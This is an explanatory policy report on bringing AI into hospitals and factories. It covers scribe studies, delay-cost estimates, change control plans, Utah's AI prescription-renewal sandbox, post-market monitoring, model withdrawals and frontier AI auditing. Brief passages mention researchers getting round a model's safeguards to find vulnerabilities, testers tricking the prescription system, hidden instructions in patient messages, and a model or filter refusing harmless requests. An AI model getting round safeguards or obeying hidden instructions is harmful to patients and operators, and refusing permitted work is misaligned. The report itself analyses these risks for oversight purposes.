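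The trial in two states found a larger saving, and Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that clinicians were also less exhausted, which matters to a hospital that is losing staff. But these gains do not necessarily let the hospital treat more patients. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a non-randomized study of more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes and 6,770 who did not. The users saved 16 minutes of documentation a day but saw only half a patient more each week. They may have spent the rest of the time on longer conversations or breaks, which have some value but do not shorten waiting lists.

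*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* lists a small emergency-department study in which doctors spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe and 1.8 minutes with a human one. An AI scribe may save time for a doctor who types her own notes but slow down one who already has a human scribe.

### More activity, but not always more profit

Firms show a similar gap between activity and results. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The share of all respondents who saw any effect on earnings was 37% in both years, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*.

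These are managers' own answers, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. The 37% also doesn't measure how large the effects were, so earnings from AI could have grown a lot in the firms that already had some. Firms that have only just introduced agents may see the profit next year. Running costs are another possible reason, and FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that they are limiting AI use at several companies.

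MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. People still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth building. If they were already busy, faster coding mostly adds to the work waiting for them.

The evidence for factories is thinner. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that only 3% of respondents to the same McKinsey survey were scaling agents in manufacturing, the lowest figure for any business function, compared with 12% for IT. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries. A factory that tries the maintenance agent would therefore do better to measure hours of unplanned stoppage than how quickly the agent books repairs. If it halves the booking time but a new bearing still takes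 three weeks to arrive, the factory will have more work orders while the pump stays idle.

### How to estimate the cost of a delay

A rough estimate needs four numbers:

cost of delay = (people affected per month × benefit per person × months of delay) − harm that the check prevents.

Delaying deployment for a safety check does more harm than good when the benefits lost during the delay outweigh the harm the check prevents. A factory can calculate this in money. If unplanned stoppages cost €50,000 a month and the agent would cut that by a fifth, a six-month delay costs €60,000, minus any losses the check prevents. The calculation is harder in healthcare because the benefits are less certain and the harms are of different kinds.

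Penda Health, the company that runs the Nairobi clinics, has over 1,000 visits a day, or about 30,000 a month. Suppose a network of that size wants a new consultation aid that works about as well as the one in the trial, and a regulator wants six months to check it first. The delay would affect 180,000 visits. Suppose also that there is a one-in-four chance that the new aid has a fault which, without the check, would cause four extra treatment failures per 1,000 visits for a year before anyone noticed. If the check always finds the fault and the firm repairs it, the expected number of failures it prevents is

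0.25 × 360,000 × 0.004 = 360.

The assumptions about the fault are invented. The range for the benefit comes from Agweyu and colleagues.

| Effect of the aid per 1,000 visits | Failures it would prevent in six months | Failures the check prevents | Net effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fewer failures | 2,340 | 360 | 1,980 more failures |
| 5 fewer | 900 | 360 | 540 more |
| 2 fewer | 360 | 360 | No difference |
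| 1 more | −180 | 360 | 540 fewer |

The best estimate is that waiting does harm. If the aid prevents fewer than two failures per 1,000 visits, waiting does more good than harm, and the trial results don't rule that out. But most of the plausible range is above two, so a manager who accepted these assumptions would be right to worry about the delay.

The length of the check matters as much as whether it happens. If the regulator could do the same work in two months, the best estimate of failures due to the delay would fall to 300, fewer than the 360 the check prevents. The break-even point is about 2.4 months. This is a good argument for giving regulators more staff, which people on both sides of the dispute could support.

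The choice of outcome can change the answer even more. Korom and colleagues estimated that clinicians would avoid one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits with the aid. At that rate, a six-month delay would result in about 10,000 avoidable errors, compared with 900 treatment failures. Both figures describe much the same product, but most of those errors evidently did not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. Some may have done harm later, which a 14-day trial would miss.

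Another weakness is that every failure counts the same, whether the patient needs a second course of antibiotics or dies. A check meant to prevent rare deaths will therefore look less valuable than it is. Agweyu and colleagues note that their trial could not measure rare harms with any precision.

The calculation is much less informative for a slower schedule of frontier development. Patients would lose only the improvement that a newer model would have brought, and the two Nairobi studies can't be used to estimate its size, since both used GPT-4o. The harm prevented is even harder to estimate. If holding back a model had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an attack that disrupted care for 50 million people, the expected benefit would be 500 people spared, and at one in 10,000 it would be 5,000. Nobody has data that could distinguish between those two probabilities, so the answer would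 mostly reflect what whoever did the calculation already believed.

### Is regulation the main obstacle?

The cost of delay also depends on what is causing it. If regulation holds up most products, loosening it would bring the benefits sooner. If hospitals are held up mainly by a lack of usable data, money and trained staff, they would still be waiting after the rules changed.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that all the members it interviewed use AI somewhere in their health systems, but only 10% of medical imaging applications were in use nationally. These figures come from *Responsible scale of AI in health*, the first chapter of its 2026 report *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health*. A lack of regulatory approvals is unlikely to fully explain the limited national use, because regulators, at least in the United States, have approved more AI for imaging than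 for any other medical use. In the report's summary, the OECD blames fragmented data, mismatched policies and practices, and structural and governance barriers.

Regulation is on that list, but often because countries lack rules or have incompatible ones. According to the OECD, only 18% of members were setting up an oversight body for AI in health, and the same share were drawing up a strategy for it. A hospital that does not know who is responsible for an AI product may hesitate to buy it, and fewer rules would not help. Experts at a workshop co-organised by the OECD reviewed much the same problem. AUP UNESCO Chair's *Scaling AI in Health Responsibly* says that certified tools have spread without yet bringing patients and staff meaningful, fairly shared benefits.

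The trials provide another test, because no law stopped the clinicians in them from using the software. In Los Angeles, doctors used the AI scribes in about a third of visits. In the larger American study, only 32% of users used the software in more than half of their visits. At one emergency department in the review of scribes, clinicians used the software in 11% of visits, and a tenth of the users accounted for most of those.

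Penda's experience gives some idea of the work involved. It had kept electronic records since 2017, an advantage many hospitals lack. An early version of its aid ran only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits. The company rebuilt it to run automatically, but the software slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to fix that. Even when the warnings arrived on time, clinicians with the aid left only slightly fewer serious problems uncorrected than those without it. Their results improved after colleagues coached them and managers showed them how they compared with others.

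In the later trial, the model cost about four US cents per patient, and the clinics spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics. The four cents exclude the engineers, the coaching and the record system, so they are not the full cost of the product. American note-taking software brought in $167 a month per clinician through extra visits, so a licence that costs more than that would need other benefits to justify it.

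*The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) gives more support to the view that rules are the problem. Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma reviewed 45 articles and identified fragmented regulation, heavy compliance costs for smaller firms and badly matched governance models as the main challenges. However, they searched for articles on subjects such as compliance, regulation and governance, so they were bound to find a lot about rules and little about old hospital computers. The review shows that compliance costs are a real complaint, but it can't show how they rank against other obstacles.

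A better argument for loosening the rules is that studies of hospitals that already have a product leave out the products that never reached them, including any that small firms kept off the European market because of the cost of compliance. Regulation may therefore have much more effect on whether a small firm launches a product than on how well a hospital uses it. Countries that only loosened the rules would probably see more products on sale but a smaller change in care.

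The OECD advises governments to work on several obstacles at once. *Scaling fast while doing no harm*, the closing chapter of its report, urges countries to learn from each other and adopt policies that work across borders while leaving room for local decisions. The OECD also warns in its summary that "there is also risk in inaction". In May 2026, the OECD and Spain's Ministry of Health held a conference whose proceedings have the same title as the chapter. According to TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Scaling fast while doing no harm* (2026), the conference brought together 142 experts from 34 countries, and the proceedings set out ten priority actions and stress trust and sustainable funding. A list of experts' priorities is useful to a health ministry, but it does not show how much each obstacle slows adoption.

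### Introducing a product in stages

Governments could learn much more by staggering the introduction of products they already intend to buy and using a lottery to decide which hospitals go first, as in the trial suggested for the message assistant. The note-taking trial in two states used a version of this design, bringing in practitioners in three groups. In Los Angeles, the health system compared its two scribes for two months before choosing one for all its doctors, according to MedPath's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*. The trial caused only a short delay and showed that a hospital cannot assume every such product saves time.

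Introducing the consultation aid in stages could limit the damage from a wrong guess. Suppose half the clinics start using it at once and the other half six months later, and that comparing the two groups reveals any fault by then. The figures below are the extra treatment failures compared with giving every clinic a faultless aid on the first day.

| Choice | If the aid prevents 5 failures per 1,000 visits | If it causes 1 per 1,000 |
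|---|---|---|
| Start everywhere without a check | 360 | 360 |
| Half now, half in six months | 540 | 0 |
| Check for six months, then start everywhere | 900 | −180 |

Starting in stages is worse than the best choice in both columns, but by no more than 180 failures, while each of the other choices can be worse by 540. A health system that does not yet know whether the aid works therefore has a strong reason to start in stages. This reasoning holds only if any harm stays within the clinics that start first, so it would not justify releasing a model that might help people attack other hospitals.

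A staged start would also provide evidence that ordinary trials are too small to collect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, over ten times as many as they had. The network in the example has 180,000 visits in six months, but its clinics would need to record admissions and deaths in the same way and find out what happened to patients who did not return. In the first Nairobi study, follow-up calls got answers for fewer than four in ten visits.

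Some outcomes take longer to measure than governments will want to wait. The Swedish trial enrolled its first women in April 2021, and its results on missed cancers appeared in January 2026. But early results on safety and workload came out in 2023, and a screening programme could have relied on those to introduce AI in a few regions while the trial continued.

Hospitals would have to publish what they found, including when the product made no difference. *The Franchise Model of Health AI Policy*, the Coalition for Health AI's account of the May conference, reports that shared indicators and networks for collecting evidence from everyday care do not yet exist on an adequate scale. Without them, one hospital may report minutes saved and another may report satisfied doctors, leaving a third with no way to tell whether its own patients would be better off.

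## Can approval keep up with models that change or are withdrawn?

The Swedish screening trial took almost five years to show how many cancers its software missed. Language models change much faster. The top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of how well language models perform, changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

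Regulators work more slowly. The FDA aims to decide on most De Novo applications within 150 days, not counting days spent waiting for the firm's answers. The message assistant would probably have to take this route. In the EU, European Commission surveys have found that notified bodies commonly take 13 to 18 months to issue a certificate. If the lead changed from one model to another every seven weeks, it would change about three times during the American review and eight to eleven times during the European one.

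This comparison exaggerates the problem for a hospital, because a software firm doesn't have to switch models whenever a new one takes the lead. A model that reads patients' messages well in March will still read them well in May. How long the developer keeps the approved version available matters more, as does how long the firm needs to show that a replacement is safe. Anthropic's policy has been to give customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. If the replacement needed a new 150-day review, and the firm applied on the day it got 60 days' notice, the assistant would have no approved model for 90 days.

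### Agreeing changes in advance

The FDA can avoid that gap by approving a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists future changes and the tests for each. Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve such plans in December 2022. The firm can then make the listed changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended purpose. The FDA's guidance asks for three parts, which the maker of the message assistant might write as follows:

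1. **Description of the changes.** The firm may replace the model with a newer version from the same developer and adjust its standing instructions to suit. The assistant will still rank messages from adults recovering from surgery, for a nurse to read. Replying to patients would be a new purpose, so the plan cannot cover it.
2. **Test protocol.** The firm says which past messages it will use, what result the new version must achieve, and how it will introduce the upgrade. It might run the new version unseen beside the old one for two weeks, then switch over three hospitals before the rest. It also describes how it would switch back.
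3. **Impact assessment.** The firm weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of several changes together. A new model might write such good summaries that nurses stop opening the original messages, or it might refuse to summarise a message that mentions suicide.

The test protocol needs a pass mark. Suppose the firm has 400 past messages from patients who turned out to need urgent care. The old version put 380 of them near the top of the queue, and the new one puts 382 there. Under the plan, the firm must be 95% confident that the new version's success rate is no more than two percentage points lower. The new version catches ten messages that the old one missed, but misses eight that the old one caught. Its advantage is

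(10 − 8) / 400 = 0.5 percentage points,

with a standard error of about √18 / 400, or 1.1 points. The pessimistic end of the estimate is therefore 0.5 − 1.645 × 1.06, which is 1.2 points worse than the old version, and the upgrade passes. With only 100 urgent messages and the same proportions, the firm couldn't rule out a fall of three points, and the upgrade would fail.

Somebody should still read the eight messages that only the new version missed. If five of them mention a swollen calf in the last line, the firm has good reason to stop the upgrade even though it passed. The firm should also keep the test messages away from the staff who write the model's instructions. Otherwise they may adjust the instructions until the model gets those 400 messages right, and learn little about how it handles others.

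EU device law does not yet provide for such plans, so a significant change normally goes back to the notified body. The Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise that law would introduce them.

### Changes that the supplier makes

A plan like this depends on the firm deciding when the model changes. If the model's developer replaces it without warning, patients' messages go to the new version before the firm has tested it. The FDA holds device makers responsible for software they buy from others, so the firm would be responsible even though its supplier made the change.

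Version-locking solves much of this problem. Developers usually sell access to date-stamped versions of their models, and the firm's software can request one by its exact name. The assistant then stays on the model that the regulator reviewed. When a new version appears, the firm can compare the two, as long as the developer keeps both on sale long enough.

But the lock may not cover the filters around the model. When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back on sale on 1 July 2026, after a 19-day suspension, it had added a stricter filter against hacking requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When a request is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A product set to use Fable 5 could therefore return an answer from a model that the product's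 maker had never tested.

The hospital assistant would rarely set off a hacking filter. The factory's maintenance agent might do so more often, because a request to read controller logs and list the devices on a network can look like preparation for an attack. A change control plan could state what the product does after a block, such as passing the job to a technician. The firm could also send the same 200 test messages every night and investigate if the answers changed. That would catch a large unannounced change within a day, though perhaps not before it had affected some patients.

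Version-locking has drawbacks too. The old version keeps its faults, including any vulnerability to instructions hidden in a patient's message, and the lock ends when the developer retires the model. A firm can avoid losing the model by running one whose files it holds, but it then has to maintain the safeguards that a developer would otherwise provide.

### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Regulators can use a sandbox to see how a product behaves with real patients before they write permanent rules. In Utah, for example, a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The state's AI office can relax a rule only by working with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic and the state's licensing division in October 2025 and announced the trial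 in January 2026.

The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, an American network of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If not, it refers her to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) does not allow the system to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug. The 192 medicines on its list range from vitamins to blood thinners such as apixaban, whose correct dose can depend on how well the patient's kidneys work.

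Utah agreed not to enforce its rules on unlicensed practice, and parts of its telehealth law, against this one service. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, and the trial depends on that remaining so.

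The agreement relaxes human review in stages. A doctor checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check each renewal afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor. Doctronic must log each decision and report to the state every month, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

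These are substantial safeguards, as *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) acknowledges, but 250 patients are too few to reveal rare errors. If the system made one dangerous mistake in every thousand renewals, the chance of seeing none among 250 would be

0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 78%.

Press accounts of the stages differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would make the check much more thorough. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in the second stage. The state should say which version applies, because the difference amounts to hundreds of unchecked renewals.

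In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. Out of every 100 requests, neither doctor was ready to approve about two of the recommended renewals, and doctors thought about nine referrals were unnecessary.

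All the reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The second opinions also favour the company, because it sought them only where the first doctor had hesitated, and a second doctor might have objected to some renewals that the first approved. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found possible ways to trick the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that there was not yet robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most measurements of it for later stages.

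In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial's immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although Doctronic's proposal included sharing results with the state medical board. The board argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgement, because without one patients can stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. The trial continued, and the state's AI office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

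The board's argument is strongest where a safe renewal depends on facts the patient may not know, such as her latest kidney test. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the system should be required to have access to her existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the advantages of this access with the information that American clinicians ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without seeing the patient.

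Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes significant changes to a tool that regulators have already accepted, with less scrutiny than it faced at first, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's review stages are based on the number of patients, regardless of model version, so Doctronic could reach the last stage, replace its model, and still have doctors check only 5–10% of renewals.

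Smaller changes raise the same problem. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests it now refers to doctors. This would help the nine patients in a hundred whose referral seemed unnecessary, but it might also add to the two doubtful renewals. Finding out would require doctors to review every case again for a while after the change. The state's AI office says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

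Utah has since set stricter conditions for at least one newer trial. In October 2026 it announced three more trials, for pelvic floor exercises, prescription renewals and acne treatment, and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Nolla Health's acne product can issue first-time prescriptions, and two doctors check each one at first. Review can become lighter only if the AI agrees with the doctors at least 95% of the time and never misses a reason to refuse the medicine or call a doctor, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

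One benchmark in Doctronic's agreement is how often doctors concur with its system, but the agreement sets no pass mark. If the pass mark were 95%, Doctronic would fail on the first doctor's verdict alone (91%) but pass if second opinions were counted (97%). A pass mark is therefore of little use unless the state also decides beforehand how to count disagreements.

### Sandboxes in Britain and the EU

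Other sandboxes relax fewer rules. The AI Airlock is Britain's first sandbox for AI medical devices, according to the UK government's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*. In its pilot phase, the London company Newton's Tree tested software that monitors hospitals' other AI products for drops in performance. In October 2025 the British government proposed a more ambitious AI Growth Lab, which would suspend or adapt particular rules for products being tested. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, and the Digital Omnibus delayed the deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027.

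| | AI Airlock (UK) | AI Growth Lab (UK, proposed) | AI Act sandboxes (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A few AI medical devices at a time | Several sectors, including healthcare and advanced manufacturing | AI systems under development, before sale |
| Rules relaxed | None; firms explore how to meet existing ones | Selected rules, for a limited time | No duties, but no fines under the Act for firms that follow the authority's guidance in good faith |
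| Safeguards | Work with the regulator, often on simulated cases | Supervision, with some rights and safety rules off limits | An agreed plan; the authority can stop the test; the firm remains liable for harm |
| Results | Lessons for guidance and future law | None yet | An exit report that can speed up later assessment |
| Main weakness | Little evidence on patients' health | Pressure to keep a popular product after the trial ends | Late, and countries may run them differently |

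The Airlock and the EU sandboxes are safer for patients than Utah's approach, but they provide less evidence of what would happen if a rule were removed. If a firm meets every existing duty during its trial, the regulator learns how hard the duties are to meet, but not whether patients would have come to harm without them. Utah's trial can provide some of that evidence because it removes the requirement for a licensed prescriber one step at a time. An EU sandbox also can't shorten a notified body's work by much unless the body accepts the exit report in place of some of its own tests.

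### Watching the product after launch

Once the assistant is in general use, post-market monitoring has to catch what the trials missed. A useful log would record each message, the ranking and summary it received, and the exact version of the model and instructions. It would also record whether a filter was triggered, when the nurse opened the message, and whether she changed the ranking. The hospital has to add what happened to the patient, because the software firm can't see, for example, that the patient came back two days later with a clot in her lung.

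The software firm reviews the logs, the hospital looks into incidents on its own wards, and the regulator mostly sees what those two report. In the EU, a device maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. American hospitals must report a death or serious injury linked to a device within ten working days. Neither rule sets the error rate at which a hospital should switch off its assistant, so the hospital and the firm need to agree on one before they start.

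At the earlier rate of one serious misranking in a thousand messages, a hospital with 300 messages a day should expect nine a month. It might decide to stop the assistant in any month with 15 or more. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce such a month about once in two years. If an update doubles the error rate, the hospital has a 79% chance of stopping the assistant within a month.

| | Errors the hospital expects to see per month | The same after the rate doubles | Assistant stops at | Monthly chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling within a month |
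|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 messages a day, every error found | 9 | 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| 300 messages a day, one error in ten found | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 | 6% | 27% |
| 30 messages a day, every error found | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3 | 6% | 27% |

Under-reporting therefore does as much damage as having only a tenth of the patients. It is also likely, because a nurse who finds an urgent message late may blame a busy evening rather than the model's ranking. In 2025 Glenn Cohen and colleagues examined the FDA's database of adverse events for about 950 AI devices and judged the system insufficient for assessing their safety. Many other products may never enter that system. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warns that many generative AI tools could reach clinics without FDA vetting under the agency's new guidance.

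The last row of the table shows why a small hospital can't monitor the assistant on its own, however careful its staff are. Ten such hospitals could match the odds in the first row by pooling their figures, if they used the same version and counted errors the same way. The software firm is best placed to organise this, but a bad result would harm it most, so a regulator or a group of hospitals should be able to see the pooled data too. Random checks of messages ranked as routine, as in the trial suggested earlier, would also reduce under-reporting.

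Part of this is easier for factories. A pump that seizes leaves a record even if nobody reports it, so the plant can compare breakdowns with the agent's warnings.

### When a working model disappears

A hospital can also lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to how it performed there. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

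The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same ones. Every product built on Fable 5 lost access to it without anyone having to find a fault in the model's medical or industrial work. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counted 19 days until access returned on Anthropic's own services. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

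Anthropic's account mentions no hospital or factory that had to stop work. Probably few did, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order came. No medical product that needed months of testing could have been running on it. A similar order against a model that device makers had relied on for a year would be a much harder test.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5.5 from some products was more ordinary. A developer may remove a model from its chat application but keep selling access to software firms, so a hospital needs to know the retirement date for the service its supplier buys.

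OpenAI's September pause also covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use lets an agent book a technician or change a pump's speed. If the pause had covered customers' products, the maintenance agent might have suddenly stopped working while the message assistant carried on. News agencies reported it as a pause in training, which suggests it mainly affected OpenAI's own work. None of these three events is publicly known to have interrupted care or production, though a hospital has little reason to publicize such a failure.

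### Who has to provide a fallback?

Since January 2025, EU device law has normally required a manufacturer that expects to stop supplying a device to give six months' warning if the interruption could seriously harm patients. The developer of an AI model used in the device has no matching duty. A software firm that gets 60 days' notice from the model's developer can't give its hospitals six months. It would need a longer notice period in its contract with the developer, or a replacement model that it had already tested.

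The EU already has a stricter rule for banks. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to have a tested plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. Extending that rule to hospitals would be reasonable for products that set the order in which staff see patients, but excessive for software that drafts appointment letters. The security agencies similarly advise plant operators to keep conventional or manual control available.

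The software firm and the hospital could prepare several fallbacks for the message assistant:

- **The previous version of the model.** This is cheap and already tested, but it fails if the developer withdraws both versions.
- **A model from another developer.** This would survive an order against one company. The firm would have to test every change to the assistant on two models.
- **Fixed rules.** A simple program could move messages containing "chest pain" or "short of breath" to the top. It would miss badly spelled emergencies, but it needs no outside supplier.
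- **More staff.** If 90 messages are waiting at six in the evening and each takes two minutes, one nurse needs three hours to read them in order. The patient with the swollen calf might be the last.

The hospital should test its fallback before it needs it, for example by switching the assistant off for one evening a month with a second nurse on duty. Such advice is sensible but largely unproven. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* cautions that many of the safeguards it describes are theoretical or rest on expert opinion, and have not been trialled in real health systems.

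Fallbacks matter not only to hospital managers but also to people who want to secure frontier models first. A regulator will hesitate to withdraw a model that has become dangerous if thousands of clinics can't work without it, so it helps if hospitals can manage without the model for a month. Anthropic wants governments to follow a durable and transparent process when they intervene in releases, so that users have some certainty about their access.

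### Errors before and after an update

People who want faster approval believe that most updates improve a product or barely change it. Those who want regulators to check each new version worry about the updates that make it worse. Neither side knows how often that happens with medical products, because firms rarely publish comparisons between versions.

For each update, a firm with a change control plan could publish how many urgent messages each version missed, how many only the new version missed, and what reviewers found in live use during the three months before and after. The firm has to do this work anyway. Utah could obtain similar figures soon, because it can ask Doctronic to add any relevant information to the monthly reports, including the model version behind each result. It also expects an account of safety, benefits and lessons by the end of a trial's eleventh month, according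 to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*.

Regulators could safely let firms make more changes under a plan if updates almost never increased serious errors, but would have good reason to examine each update themselves if one in ten did. Telling these cases apart would take many updates. By the rule of three, even twenty updates in a row with no increase in serious errors would be consistent with a true rate of harmful updates of up to about 15%. A product that changed its model every seven weeks would need more than two and a half years to get through twenty updates, so regulators would have to combine results from many products to get an answer sooner.

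## Who should vouch for a model, and who pays when it fails?

A hospital that buys the message assistant has to rely on someone else's judgment of the model inside it. Its staff can try the product on old messages, but they can't see how the developer trained the model, how well it guards the files, or which bad test results it never published. The developer knows all this, but it profits from the sale. Regulators can demand answers but have few people to check them.

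Some people want independent experts to examine developers before anything goes wrong. Others trust lawsuits and insurance more, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. The two approaches reinforce each other. An injured patient needs evidence of what the developer did, which an audit could supply, and auditors will look harder if a patient can sue them over a careless report.

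Any assurance about a model can fail in two ways. It may be out of date, as when a hospital relies in November on tests of a version that the developer replaced in May. Or the person giving it may not be independent, because they rely on the developer for their next contract.

### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safety audits of AI developers by outside bodies with access to internal evidence. The audits would cover models no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including false medical information), theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, they would check whether the developer's safety claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice.

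The audit would cover the whole company because a sound model can still do harm in a badly run organisation. An open internet connection in a contractor's test environment led to Anthropic's breaches, and an auditor who tested only the model would have missed it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole.

They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much the auditor had to take on trust:

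| Level | What the auditor can establish | Can anyone do it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes; it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
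| AAL-3 | The same range of risks, with fewer assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

Higher-level audits require more access. This can include the model's internals, the training process, governance records, interviews with staff, and records of how the company used its computers, which might reveal an undisclosed training run. To protect trade secrets, part of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a shortened version.

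A hospital manager who hears that a model "has been audited" should ask at what level, because at AAL-1 or AAL-2 a company determined to mislead its auditor might succeed.

Even AAL-1 would improve on much of current practice. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments use only public information and products. Developers that give deeper access usually negotiate a private contract, and can influence the assessment's timing, what it covers and what the public learns. The EU's Code of Practice concentrates on responsibilities inside the company. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers are to assign four of them, including "risk assurance". That should help a board learn about problems, but a developer's own employees can't give a hospital independent assurance. The Code also calls for outside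 evaluators to test some models, which is a narrower job than auditing the company.

Frontier models change too often for an annual audit to be enough. The proposal is to examine what changes slowly, such as governance, at set intervals, review the company again after a new release or a serious incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. For example, a finding about how the model handles hidden instructions in a patient's message might lapse when the developer changed its filters. This deals with the first failure if someone tells the software firm and the hospital on the day the finding lapses.

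*Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors who work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they could benefit from the market it recommends. That is a reason to want evidence that audits work before governments make the expensive kind compulsory, though it doesn't undermine the paper's argument about access.

### Who pays the auditor

Accounting shows what can go wrong when the client pays the auditor. In 2000 the auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for non-audit work. Enron collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose their financial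 ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays may do more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied private auditors who measured pollution at industrial plants. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

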